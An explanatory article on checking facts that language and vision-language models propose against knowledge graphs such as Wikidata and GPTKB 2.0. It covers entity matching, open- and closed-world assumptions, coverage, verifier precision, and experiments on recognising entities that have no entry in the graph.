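# Checking Language and Vision-Language Model Output Against a Knowledge Graph to Separate New Facts from Errors

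## What has to be sorted: known facts, duplicates, new facts and errors

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities, which can be people, places, paintings or concepts such as "bed". Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, as in (*Olympia*, creator, Édouard Manet). Some objects are plain values, such as dates or heights, rather than entities. "Knowledge base" is an older name for much the same thing, and Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) use the two terms interchangeably in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*.

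Every entity has an identifier because names don't identify entities reliably. In Wikidata, the largest public graph, *Olympia* is Q737062. Wikidata also has two items called "Elvis Presley", Q303 for the singer and Q610926 for his album of the same name. One item can also have dozens of names across languages and spellings, all of which lead to the same identifier.

Wikidata opened in 2012, and volunteers and software bots edit it much as they edit Wikipedia. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase* reports over 120 million items, which over 24,000 volunteers check and extend. DBpedia dates from 2007 and consists of facts that software extracts from Wikipedia. YAGO, a project of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, began in a similar way and now draws on Wikidata. Search engines, question-answering systems and voice assistants use graphs like these.

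None of these graphs is complete. Razniewski and colleagues give several reasons: the sources have gaps, some sources are in print or on parts of the web that software cannot reach, extraction programs miss facts, and volunteers have limited time. *OMNIA* (2026) adds that graphs built by language models are also incomplete, and that many of their missing triples are implicit in the source text but the model failed to extract them. A graph's coverage is the share of the true facts in question that it already holds, and it can be very low. In a 2018 measurement cited by *GenIC* (2025), only 0.5% of the football players in Wikidata had a highly complete entry.

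Low cost is a large part of why people now turn to language models. Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, quote a 2018 estimate of about $2 per statement entered by hand and about one cent per statement extracted by software. They put their own cost with GPT-3, a model from 2020, at about 0.7 cents for each statement they kept. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built a graph called GPTKB 2.0 entirely from facts elicited from GPT-5.1. It has 38.4 million triples and cost $6,992 in model calls, which is less than a fiftieth of a cent per triple. Of 1,000 entities they sampled from it, 36.8% had no entry in Wikidata. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the graph contains a lot of new knowledge or a lot of invention.

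### Four kinds of candidate

A candidate is a triple or entity that a model has proposed and nobody has yet accepted. Manet's *The Reading* (about 1865 to 1873) can illustrate the kinds of candidate. The museum page "The Met's *Reading*" describes Manet's wife Suzanne in a white muslin dress, a pale sofa, light filtering through sheer curtains, a plant at the left, and Léon standing behind his mother with a book.

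Zhang, Mimouni and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Cultural Heritage Knowledge Graph Extension with Language and Vision Models*, used a language model and a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) to extend a graph of French museum objects. They print a sample output that fits this painting, though they do not name it. Suppose the graph already records that Manet made the picture and that it depicts Suzanne and a curtain. Then:

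- (*The Reading*, creator, Édouard Manet) is a known fact.
- (*The Reading*, depicts, "Curtains") is a duplicate. The graph has "curtain", and the model has produced the plural.
- (*The Reading*, depicts, sofa) is true and new.
- (*The Reading*, depicts, candlestick) would be an error. It is not in the sample output, but Zhang and colleagues found their models adding candlesticks to other paintings, dim interiors with tables where no candlestick was present.

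Underneath the list are two yes-or-no questions, and *BLADE* (2026), a paper on predicting missing triples, gives each its own variable: y = 1 if the triple is true, and o = 1 if the graph records it. The creator triple has y = 1 and o = 1. The sofa has y = 1 and o = 0, and the candlestick has y = 0 and o = 0. "Curtains" belongs with the creator triple, except that a program comparing spellings will wrongly conclude that o = 0. (The remaining combination, y = 0 and o = 1, is an error already in the graph. Comparing candidates with the graph cannot catch it and will in fact confirm it.)

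A program can look up o but not y. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown, not false, so o = 0 does not determine y. A program therefore cannot tell the sofa from the candlestick using the graph alone. Both are unmatched candidates, meaning the pipeline has found no equivalent for them in the graph. Zhang and colleagues expect three types of raw output: answers already in the graph, synonyms, and answers new to the graph. Errors have no separate type and end up among the new answers, where later checks have to find them.

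### The pipeline, step by step

Real systems skip steps or merge them, but a full pipeline runs roughly in this order.

1. Propose. Someone prompts a model with an entity, often with a relation, a text or a picture as well, and collects the output. Hu and colleagues started from one entity, the engineer Vannevar Bush, asked GPT-5.1 for facts about him, and then did the same for the new entities in the answers, and so on outward. This step removes nothing. All four kinds come out of it mixed together.

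2. Put the output into triple form. A program parses the text and decides whether each object is an entity or a plain value. That can depend on context: in GPTKB 2.0 the string 01099 is a postcode in a triple about a district of Dresden and a band in a triple about one of its members. Unreadable output drops out here, but the four kinds all remain.

3. Match entities. Models return names, so the pipeline has to find the identifier, if there is one, that each name belongs to. Most systems begin with embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two pieces of text are similar in meaning. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenSPARQL*, used embedding similarity to map 83% of the entities that three open-weight models named, with a single wrong match. Hu and colleagues retrieve the five most similar entries and then have a second model, GPT-5-mini, pick one of the five, "None of the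 above" or "Unsure". Matching is the step that deals with duplicates, since "Curtains" receives the identifier of "curtain" and no second entry comes into being. A name that finds no match may belong to a new entity, to an invented one, or to an old one that the search missed.

4. Compare with stored facts. Once every part of the triple has an identifier this is a simple lookup. It removes known facts, including the ones that arrived under another name.

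5. Check the rules. The graph's ontology is its set of formal rules about types and relations, for example that only a person can have a spouse. A triple that gave *The Reading* a husband would fail. The candlestick passes, because paintings can perfectly well depict candlesticks. Rules therefore remove some errors, the absurd ones mostly, and a strict rule will also throw out the odd true fact. Wikidata treats its own constraints, such as one capital per territory, as alerts for editors and not as bans.

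6. Look for outside evidence. A verifier, often another model, compares the candidate with a document or an image and accepts or rejects it. This is the first point at which the sofa and the candlestick can part ways. Zhang and colleagues asked BLIP, a vision-language model from 2022, whether a sofa was in the image, and the answer was yes. Their candlesticks, however, were among the errors that survived validation. They put this down to learned associations between certain scenes and certain objects, and a verifier with the same associations as the proposing model is a poor guard against them.

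7. Accept, reject or send to a person. A person with the right sources can remove any of the kinds that are left, but slowly. An accepted triple should carry its provenance, the record of where the fact came from, so that someone can check it again later. GPTKB 2.0 attaches none to its individual triples.

### Measuring the result

Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are true. Recall is the share of true candidates that the pipeline accepts. Say a model proposes 200 triples of which 120 are true, and the pipeline accepts 100, of which 90 are true. Precision is 90/100, or 90%, and recall is 90/120, or 75%. (The survey by Razniewski and colleagues also uses "recall" for what is called coverage above. The two are easy to confuse: a true fact that no model ever proposed counts against the graph's coverage and has no effect on the pipeline's recall.)

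Stricter acceptance usually raises precision and lowers recall, and people who run large graphs tend to prefer that trade-off. Veseli and colleagues note that YAGO succeeded partly because its validated accuracy was above 95%, and that Google kept its Knowledge Vault out of production partly because its accuracy did not reach 99%. Precision also depends on which candidates are counted. Stored facts are mostly true, so a pipeline that accepted them again could report high precision while adding no new facts.

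Precision and recall do not show whether the matching step worked, and that step can make its own errors. One is a false merge, which treats two different things as one entity. Hu and colleagues give the example of Munich the city and *Munich* the 2005 film. Merging them would record the city as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. A false merge can also cause a new fact to be discarded as a duplicate. In the Manet example, "Their son, Leon Manet" scored 0.413 for similarity to the stored entry for his mother, "Suzanne Manet". Zhang and colleagues count only scores below 0.4 as new, so under that rule the pipeline discards the entry for the son.

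The opposite error, a false split, treats one thing as two and creates a duplicate. A program that compares only strings will make this error with "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region". It also happens when a pipeline processes "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same moment and the graph has neither, because the pipeline finds no match for either name and adds both. Such duplicates accumulate. Hu and colleagues compared GPTKB 2.0 with a version that used names as identifiers, and in that version the eurozone had 365 members. With matching it had 30, and the true number is 21.

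### Why link-prediction scores do not fit

Research on completing knowledge graphs is older than large language models and has its own standard scores, which come from link prediction. The tester hides some of the graph's triples, gives a program an incomplete query such as (*The Reading*, depicts, ?), and has it rank every entity in the graph as a possible answer. Hits at 10 is the share of queries for which the hidden answer ranks in the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank for the hidden answers, so first place earns 1, second place 1/2 and fiftieth place 1/50.

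*Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) shows that MRR and hits at k can rank two programs in opposite order. Program A ranks three hidden answers 1st, 2nd and 50th, and program B ranks them 2nd, 2nd and 5th. A has the higher MRR, 0.51 to 0.40, but B has all three answers in the top five and A has only two, so B scores higher on hits at 5. Hits at 10 would give the same result.

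The ranking covers only entities already in the graph, so no score based on it can credit a model for proposing a new one. If the graph has no entry for a sofa, "sofa" has no rank, and neither hits at 10 nor MRR can count it. Zhang and colleagues set these scores aside because they measure links between existing entities.

Even among existing entities, a true answer that the graph lacks counts as a mistake. Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, asked a link-prediction program which sports the 1956 Summer Olympics included. The test set had two answers, swimming and sailing, and both ranked 5th, giving a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 20%. The four sports ranked above them, water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, were also at the Games, but the graph lacked those facts. After the researchers added the missing sports they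 had found to the answers, MRR rose to 82% with no change to the program.

They also derived an approximation for how the score behaves in general. Take a query with N true answers, let β be the chance that the graph lacks any one of them, and let ℓ be the chance that the program recognises a true answer as true. Then

MRR ≈ (ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1)).

With 20 true answers and half of them missing, a perfect program (ℓ = 1) has an expected MRR of about 0.28, and a program that recognises only half of the answers has one of about 0.22. This large difference in ability changes the score by only about 0.06, and this gap shrinks further as the number of answers grows.

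Average scores are also weighted toward well-known entities. Moon and colleagues found that RotatE beat RNNLogic in most bands of entity popularity but had a lower overall MRR, because well-connected entities dominate the average. Language models often propose facts about obscure entities. Among the sampled GPTKB 2.0 entities that Wikidata lacked, 89% occurred fewer than five times in the whole graph.

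A ranking puts some entity first for every query, even when the query has no true answer, so a model can have a good MRR while its top answer is often false. Veseli and colleagues write that such metrics "provide no bounds on precision". *BLADE* gets closer to what a pipeline needs by also reporting precision among a fixed number of top-ranked candidates, set by how many a person has time to check. However, the true candidates in that test are still triples removed from the graph beforehand. An entity that was never in the graph has no stored answer to compare with, so someone has to check a sample of the accepted candidates against the real world.

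## What a fact's absence from the graph can prove

The closed-world assumption, the opposite of the open-world assumption, treats a missing fact as false. Reiter (1977) explained both in *On Closed World Data Bases*, using an airline as the example. If the airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a reader can safely conclude that the flight does not go there, because the airline knows all its own flights.

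The closed-world assumption also saves storage. Reiter gives the example of a school with four teachers and three students, where four facts state who teaches whom and eight state who doesn't. In most real databases, negative facts outnumber positive ones by much more, so people store only the positive ones and treat a missing fact as false. This works only if somebody knows everything about the relation. If nobody knows whether teacher a teaches student C, the missing entry can't be treated as a "no".

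A company's list of employees meets that condition, but Wikidata does not. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the problem using a small graph in which Marie Curie's only citizenship is Polish. The closed-world assumption correctly implies that she was not an Australian citizen. It also implies that she was not a French or Russian citizen, but she was both. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is "unknown" in all three cases, and no question ever gets the answer "no". Under that assumption, a search for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens returns nobody, since the graph might lack the US citizenship of any of them.

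The closed-world assumption requires rejecting every candidate that has no match in the graph, so the graph could never grow. The open-world assumption gives no grounds for rejecting any candidate. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) illustrates the resulting difficulty for an evaluator. It compares graphs built by language models with a reference graph and puts all extra triples in a single class, "hallucinated or additional".

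### Partial completeness

A rule miner searches a graph for regularities, for example that the husband of a child's mother is usually the child's father. It needs counterexamples to score such a rule, but graphs hardly ever store false statements. Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues (2013), in *AMIE*, therefore used the partial completeness assumption, which falls between treating every missing fact as false and treating every missing fact as unknown. If the graph lists at least one object for a subject and relation, the list is assumed to be complete. If it lists none, nothing is assumed. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) also calls this the local closed-world assumption.

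The assumption that a graph has either all of an entity's values for a relation or none works well for dates of birth. A person has only one, so if the graph has a date for Manet and a model proposes a different one, at least one of the two is wrong. Capitals work the same way. The *AMIE* paper argues that the assumption also holds for most relations that are nearly single-valued. It argues that the assumption is reasonable even for other relations when software has extracted the graph from one source, because such graphs usually do contain all the values or none.

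The partial completeness assumption works badly for what a painting depicts. Zhang and colleagues started with three "depicts" entries for a painting called *Saint George and the Dragon*: the saint, the dragon and "man". Their pipeline added five more, including a horse. Under the assumption, all five would be false. Their graph has 14,491 paintings, with 14,600 "creator" triples (about one per painting) and 58,261 "depicts" triples (about four per painting). There is no reason to think a painting with four "depicts" entries has only four things in it.

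For some relations, it isn't even clear what a complete list would contain. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of hobbies. Einstein played the violin, but it isn't clear whether going for walks or eating chocolate would also count. The same question arises for the belt and the collar in a portrait. Someone has to define what counts for such relations before anyone can judge whether a list is complete.

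*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) measured how often the two assumptions hold in the December 2015 version of Wikidata. Each percentage below is the share of lists assumed to be complete that were in fact complete.

| Relation | Closed-world | Partial completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 36% | 100% |
| Country of citizenship | 27% | 95% |
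| Spouse | 40% | 88% |
| Alma mater | 82% | 80% |
| Brother | 86% | 57% |
| Child | 54% | 15% |

The 100% for place of birth is true by definition, since everyone has exactly one and a list with one entry is complete. For relations without such a rule, the researchers paid crowd workers to look for further objects on up to four web pages, and kept only the answers on which all three workers agreed. Workers could judge a list complete when a missing name was on a page they hadn't checked, so these figures are probably too high.

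The row for children is unusual because partial completeness does much worse there than the cruder closed-world assumption. Most people with no child in Wikidata had none that the workers could find, but people with one child listed usually had more. A program that rejected a second child because the graph already had a first would be relying on partial completeness where it usually fails.

Rejecting a candidate fact because it is absent from the graph is safer when the number of true values is known. In YAGO, lists of a person's parents were complete only 37% of the time when they had at least one entry, but always when they had two. Razniewski and colleagues give the Nobel Prize in Physics as an example. If the graph has 218 winners and 218 is the right number, a pipeline should reject every further candidate.

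Even a rule miner built around partial completeness produced mostly false predictions outside the graph. In the *AMIE* experiments, Galárraga and colleagues mined rules from one version of YAGO, removed every prediction already in it, and checked the rest against a later version and, by sample, against Wikipedia. The ten best rules gave 135,000 new predictions, of which 39% were correct. Those predictions came from logical rules in 2013, not from language models, and the share of unmatched candidates that are correct depends on their source and on how full the graph already is.

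### How many unmatched candidates are true

Let p be the generator's precision, meaning the share of its raw proposals that are true. Let c be the graph's coverage, here the share of those true proposals that the graph already holds. A proposal is then true and stored with probability pc, true and missing with probability p(1 − c), and false with probability 1 − p. If no false proposal matches the graph, and if entity matching is perfect, the unmatched candidates are the true-and-missing ones plus all the false ones. So

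share of unmatched candidates that are true = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)).

Take 100 candidates with p = 0.9 and c = 0.8. Ninety are true, and the graph already has 72 of them. That leaves 18 new facts and 10 errors, so only 18/28, or 64%, of the unmatched candidates are true. The model was right nine times out of ten, but the lookup removed most of its correct answers and none of its mistakes. (The sampled GPTKB 2.0 entities that were missing from Wikidata likewise had a lower verification rate than the rest.)

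Reiter's two assumptions are the extreme cases of this formula. When c = 1, the share is zero, and anything missing from the graph is false. When c = 0, the share is p, and a failed lookup carries no information. Between these extremes, absence multiplies a candidate's odds of being true by 1 − c, so it counts more against the candidate when the graph is more complete. In the example, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1.8:1.

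The difficulty is that a pipeline observes neither p nor c. It observes only that 72 candidates matched and 28 didn't. This is a familiar problem in machine learning, where the data consist of some labelled positives and a mixed remainder. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give medical records as one case (a record that doesn't mention diabetes may belong to an undiagnosed diabetic) and knowledge base completion as another. Their formula for the share of positives in the remainder gives the same result as the one above, but starts from the match rate m:

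share = ((1 − c) / c) × (m / (1 − m)).

If 72 of 100 candidates match the graph (m = 0.72), the share of the 28 unmatched candidates that are true still depends on the graph's coverage, c. That share is 0% at c = 1, 29% at c = 0.9, 86% at c = 0.75, and 100% at c = 0.72.

So the estimate of c has to come from outside the lookup. Sometimes the true total is known. Razniewski and colleagues say that Curie received 37 awards, and their sample graph has two, so its coverage is 5.4%. When no total is known, it can be estimated with methods borrowed from ecology. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in the next catch. The version for Wikidata treats each edit as a catch. The estimated coverage of a class is 1 − f₁/n, where n is the number of its entities that appear in a sample of edits and f₁ is the number that appear exactly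 once. In tests, estimators of this kind converged on the right total for five of eight classes.

Those methods estimate coverage of a whole class, but neither a model's proposals nor the graph's contents are a random sample of it. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, observe that the labelled examples in most such data are the easy or obvious ones. A graph will tend to have high coverage of famous people and low coverage of obscure ones, and coverage also differs between relations. Suppose the 100 candidates are 50 creators and 50 depicted objects. Of the creators, 49 are true and already stored, and one is wrong. Of the objects, 23 are true and stored, 18 are true and new, and nine are wrong. The totals are the same as before (72 known, 18 new, 10 wrong), so 64% of the unmatched candidates are still true, but the one unmatched creator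 is false and two thirds of the unmatched objects are true.

The two assumptions behind the formula also fail in practice. If two of the ten errors repeat errors already in the graph, the share of the unmatched group that is true rises to 18/26, or 69%, but only because those two errors are now accepted as known facts. If matching misses 5% of the 72 known facts, about 3.6 duplicates join the unmatched group, and the share that is both true and new falls to 57%. Checking for truth won't remove those duplicates, because they are true.

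### Adding a verifier

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of true candidates and 20% of errors. On average, it passes 16.2 of the 18 new facts and 2 of the 10 errors. Precision is then 16.2/18.2, or 89%, and the pipeline loses 1.8 new facts. The verifier multiplies the odds that a candidate is true by 90/20, or 4.5, raising them from 1.8:1 to 8.1:1.

The next table keeps p at 0.9 and the verifier's pass rate for true claims at 90%. It varies the coverage and the share of errors the verifier passes.

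| Coverage | New facts per 100 candidates | Errors per 100 candidates | True share before verifier | Precision, 5% of errors pass | Precision, 20% pass | Precision, 40% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 10 | 82% | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 18 | 10 | 64% | 97% | 89% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 47% | 94% | 80% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 10 | 31% | 89% | 67% | 50% |
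| 0.99 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% | 62% | 29% | 17% |

Halving the share of true facts missing from the graph lowers accuracy among accepted facts as much as doubling the verifier's error rate. Starting from 0.8 coverage and a verifier that passes 20% of errors, either raising coverage to 0.9 or letting 40% of errors pass reduces that accuracy to 80%. A pipeline that works well on a sparse graph can therefore do badly on a more complete one, with no change to either model. At 0.8 coverage, reaching the 95% accuracy that YAGO was known for would require a verifier that passes no more than about 8.5% of errors, and 99% would require about 1.6%.

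Adding accepted candidates to the graph has the same effect. If the pipeline adds its 18.2 accepted candidates and the model later proposes the same 100 again, 9.8 remain unmatched, of which 1.8 (18%) are true. The two errors the pipeline accepted now match the graph and look like known facts.

The 90% pass rate for truths is also optimistic if it comes from well-known facts, because a verifier model may not know obscure entities. *CREATE* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to judge triples and compared its verdicts with human labels on 346 of them. Obscure entities were among the most common sources of error. The model rejected a triple linking the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann on the grounds that it could find no verifiable record of McPhail. This is the closed-world assumption applied to the model's memory instead of the graph. If the verifier passed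 only 60% of the new facts in the worked example, precision would fall only slightly, to 84%, but the pipeline would lose 7.2 of the 18 new facts.

### Why precision on a balanced test does not carry over

Researchers often test a verifier on equal numbers of true and false statements, but its precision depends on the mix of the two. On 50 of each, the verifier above passes 45 truths and 10 errors, for a precision of 82%. The same verifier has a precision of 89% on the 28 unmatched candidates and 98% on all 100 raw proposals, which include known facts. On a stream in which one candidate in ten is true, its precision would be 33%.

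The two pass rates carry over to new data better than precision does. Someone who knows them and roughly what share of the new candidates are true can estimate the precision to expect. But the rates hold only if the new candidates are about as hard to judge as the test items, and the McPhail case is a reason to doubt that.

Veseli and colleagues ran into both problems with GPT-3 in 2023. They used facts already in Wikidata to set a confidence threshold for each relation, aiming for a precision between 75% and 95%. They then applied the thresholds to entities for which Wikidata had no value, and people checked 800 of the resulting predictions using web search. Accuracy was 100% for official languages, 30% for countries of origin, 24% for owners and 14% for capitals. Overall accuracy was 90%, but two thirds of the statements they could add came from one relation, the language a work is written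 in, where accuracy was 92%.

The result for capitals is roughly what the formula predicts. Wikidata had 111,171 capital statements, and only 973 relevant entities lacked one. Because so few were missing, many of those 973 may be places that have no capital, and any capital a model names for them is wrong.

### Matches, conflicts and gaps

Looking up a statement in the graph can produce a match, a conflict or neither. A match shows that the statement is already known, though the graph may be wrong.

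A conflict with the graph over a single-valued relation is evidence that the model is wrong, and the evidence is stronger when the graph is more reliable. Suppose the model gives the right date of birth 90% of the time, the graph is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and never produce the same wrong date. They disagree in 14.5% of cases, with the model wrong in 10% and only the graph wrong in 4.5%. The model's candidate is therefore wrong in about 69% of conflicts, or 92% if the graph is right 99% of the time. A pipeline can reasonably reject such candidates by default, though a person reviewing them would also find errors in the graph. When a relation can have many values, a new value such as a second child or a sixth depicted object doesn't contradict the graph.

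If the graph neither matches nor contradicts a candidate, the candidate is less likely to be true than it was before the lookup. How much less likely depends on the graph's coverage, a figure the pipeline usually doesn't have, so the lookup result isn't enough to accept or reject the candidate.

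## Experiments on telling new entities from duplicates

The formula for unmatched candidates assumes that the pipeline recognises every entity already in the graph. But a model returns only a name, which may differ from the graph's name for the same entity (the Big Apple for New York City) or may refer to several entities (Mercury is a planet, a metal and a Roman god).

Both problems are common. In GPTKB 2.0, the graph that Hu and colleagues built from GPT-5.1's answers, 2,316,275 different names refer to 1,592,185 entities. The United States has 128 names. The graph also has 131,990 entities that share a name with at least one other. For example, 309 entities are named "Faculty of Law" and 113 are named "Terminal 1".

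### Three ways to match a name

The simplest method counts identical strings as one entity and different strings as two, so it merges different entities that share a name and splits entities that have several names. Removing capitals and plural endings first lets software match "Curtains" with "curtain", but not "the Big Apple" with "New York". To see the effect on a small scale, Hu and colleagues built two graphs about ancient Babylon, each with 2,700 entities. In the graph built with their own matching method, 883 entities had 4,670 names between them. The graph built by comparing strings included only 447 of those 883 entities, because the process kept exploring the same entities under other names. It also treated Paris the city and Paris the Trojan prince as one entity.

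A second method merges two names when their embeddings are more similar than some threshold. *Less is More* (2025) uses this to clean up graphs built by language models, and the museum study by Zhang and colleagues also relies on a threshold. The method can find synonyms with different spellings, but identical names have identical embeddings even when they refer to different things, unless the embedding also covers a description or some context. Different things can also have very similar names. *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (2025), which describes a graph of particle physics papers, gives the example of "tracking efficiency in the vertex detector" and "tracking efficiency in the muon system". Raising the threshold to keep such pairs apart will also leave more true synonyms unmerged, so that project uses similarity only to form groups, and a language model then decides which members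 of a group are the same.

In the third method, a search produces a shortlist of likely entries, and a language model picks one or answers "none of the above". *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with embedding similarity on nine English test sets, including news, web pages and social media posts. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An embedding system that always took the nearest entry scored 82.3. When GPT-5.4-mini chose from that system's 16 nearest entries, the score rose to 88.5. The score was 86.3 when the shortlist came from BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words and needs no training.

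The gain was well above average for names shared with a more famous entity, where F1 rose from 66.3 to 83.8. For these names, the embedding system ranked the right entry first 66% of the time but had it among its top 16 about 95% of the time. In most of its errors, then, the right entry was on the list but not ranked first, and a model that reads the surrounding text can often correct this. But for "England" in reports of football matches, GPT-5.4-mini kept choosing the country over the national team, even when the team was on the list.

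The wording of the prompt also matters. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) reports an F1 of 94.95% with GPT-5 Nano, a small model, using a prompt to look for contradictions between two records instead of similarities. Under this prompt, a missing field is not evidence of a difference, which is the open-world assumption applied to matching, and the model must declare a match if it finds no contradiction. This rule suits detailed records, but it would probably merge different entities with the same name when their records contain little information.

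### Recognising that a thing has no entry

A pipeline for finding new entities depends on "none" answers, and models give too few of them. In tests by Polat and colleagues, the BM25 shortlist lacked the right entry in 9.6% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini answered "none" in only 45% of these cases and picked a wrong entry in the rest. Its "none" answers were right 75% of the time.

Every name in those tests has an entry, so the only uncertainty is whether the search found it. If a pipeline created a new entity for every "none", even the correct "none" answers would produce duplicates. When a search fails, the pipeline should therefore search again before adding anything.

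*LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) includes a test of matching descriptions of job skills to ESCO, a European taxonomy of skills and occupations. Of the 1,824 test phrases, 813 have no entry in the taxonomy. The system retrieves up to 200 entries, narrows them to ten, has an open-weight model choose ten times, and takes the majority answer. With Magistral Small, a 2025 model, it recognised between 5% and 7% of the phrases that had no entry. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, also from 2025, it recognised 28% when embeddings supplied the shortlist and 39% when BM25 did. The best version of the system scored 39.4% overall, below the 44.6% that a program would have scored by answering "no entry" every time.

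BM25 did better here even though its shortlists contained the right entry less often (81% of the time, against 96% for embeddings). A likely reason is that embeddings return entries closer in meaning to the phrase, and a close but wrong entry is harder to reject. Polat and colleagues make a similar point about their shortlists. Better retrieval can therefore increase false merges among new entities while improving accuracy on known ones.

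Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026), in *It's All About the Confidence*, link names in texts from the 19th and 20th centuries to Wikidata. They first ask a model whether any entry on a shortlist matches, and only after a "yes" do they ask which one. With a single combined question, the model tended to pick an existing entry. On one collection of old newspapers, where 43% of names had no entry, asking the two questions separately raised overall F1 from 0.49 to 0.56 for German and from 0.59 to 0.65 for French. But on classical commentaries, where almost every name has an entry, it lowered the score in all three languages.

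The next table gives their results for "no entry" answers, using the best version of the system for each set of texts. The models were open-weight and had 24 to 27 billion parameters.

| Texts | Names with no entry (all languages) | Precision of "no entry" | Recall of "no entry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English newspapers (HIPE-2020) | 26% | 70% | 80% |
| English music periodicals (MHERCL) | 29% | 59% | 80% |
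| French newspapers (NewsEye) | 43% | 84% | 56% |
| Swedish newspapers (NewsEye) | 43% | 68% | 18% |
| English classical commentaries (AJMC) | 2% | 10% | 22% |

The commentaries show the same effect that coverage had on unmatched facts. When only one name in forty is new, even a low rate of false alarms produces more names wrongly marked as new than names that are actually new, and nine out of ten "no entry" answers were wrong. The Swedish result shows a different failure, in which Gemma 3 matched most of the new names to existing entries.

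To save work, Santini and colleagues also tried skipping the model and accepting the top match whenever its similarity score was above a threshold. This worked fairly well on newspapers, which mention many famous people and places. On the music periodicals, which are full of obscure musicians and venues, the shortcut lowered F1 from 0.70 to 0.67 in English and from 0.70 to 0.63 in Italian. A high similarity score is less reliable for obscure names, and these are the names for which it matters most to determine whether the graph has an entry.

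Test labels can go out of date. When the researchers examined 100 answers that had been scored as wrong, they found that 18 were right, mostly because things with a Wikidata entry had been labeled "no entry". They attribute this to Wikidata having grown since the labels were made. Any statement that an entity is new therefore needs the date of the graph version it refers to. Wikidata also has overlapping entries, such as "Apollo" and "Phoebus" for the same god.

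Names without an entry also have to be compared with each other. *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data* (2025) describes a system for criminal investigations in which most people in the chats have no encyclopedia entry. After the system classifies "steve brown", "steve" and "Tom" as having no entry, a second program groups the first two as one new person and keeps Tom separate. Without this step, the system would create three new entities instead of two.

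### How GPTKB 2.0 matches entities

Construction of GPTKB 2.0 started from a single entity, so nearly all of its entities were new at some point, and the program had to compare them as it went along. Each entity has an identifier, a name, a one-sentence description and a list of aliases.

1. **First match.** The program retrieves the five entities whose names are most similar to the new name. GPT-5-mini sees their names and descriptions, along with the triple that the new name came from. For "Munich" in (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich), the list contains an entity described as the capital of Bavaria. A city can't be an actor's notable work, so the right answer is "None of the above". If the model picks an entity instead, the program saves the new name as an alias, and later searches can find the entity under either name. If the model answers "Unsure", the object gets no identifier.

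2. **Description.** After a "None of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a sentence about the entity from its name and triple. The Amalric triple leads to a description of the film. The triple (Europe, has major city, Munich) would lead to one of the city.

3. **Second match.** The program searches again, this time only among entities with exactly the same name, and retrieves the five with the most similar descriptions. This step is for names like "Faculty of Law". A search by name finds hundreds of equally good matches and can show the model only five, so the right one is probably missing. If GPT-5-mini again finds no match, the program creates a new entity.

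4. **Delayed processing.** The program handles many names at once. To keep two names for the same new thing from slipping in together, it groups waiting names by similarity and lets through only the earliest from each group. The rest wait for a later batch, by which time the first one has an entry to match. If a name has already gone through matching more than 50 times, all its waiting triples can go ahead together, since it almost certainly has an entry by then.

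Processing one name at a time would avoid the need for delays, but it would be too slow. Hu and colleagues estimate that an earlier method would need a year for 38 million decisions, while their whole build took 70 days. The two rounds of matching and the descriptions made up about 16% of the cost of model calls. By the time the program had explored 500,000 entities, the first round had passed about 1.5 million names as new. The second round found existing entries for 105,000 of them, or 7%.

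*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) also describes a website where users can inspect the decisions, including the entries the model could choose from and the triple it was given. For example, a user can check that "The Big Apple" became an alias of New York City because of a triple that contrasts it with the Emerald City.

### Manual tests and the one-round version

In a preliminary test on 100 matching decisions, half merges and half new entities, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini were both right 99% of the time, and the smaller GPT-5-nano was right 86% of the time. Hu and colleagues checked four samples from the finished graph by hand, which is a harder test because errors can build up during construction.

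| Decision checked | Sample | Correct | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, same name | 100 | 98% | False merge |
| Merged, different name | 100 | 91% | False merge |
| Kept apart, same name | 100 pairs | 100% | False split |
| No duplicate among the 20 most similar names | 100 entities | 95% | False split |

Merges between different names were the least reliable. One error was merging GSettings, an interface that Linux programs use to read and save settings, into dconf, the system that usually stores those settings. Someone who didn't know the software would probably make the same mistake. With a sample of 100, the true accuracy for such merges could plausibly be from about 84% to 95%.

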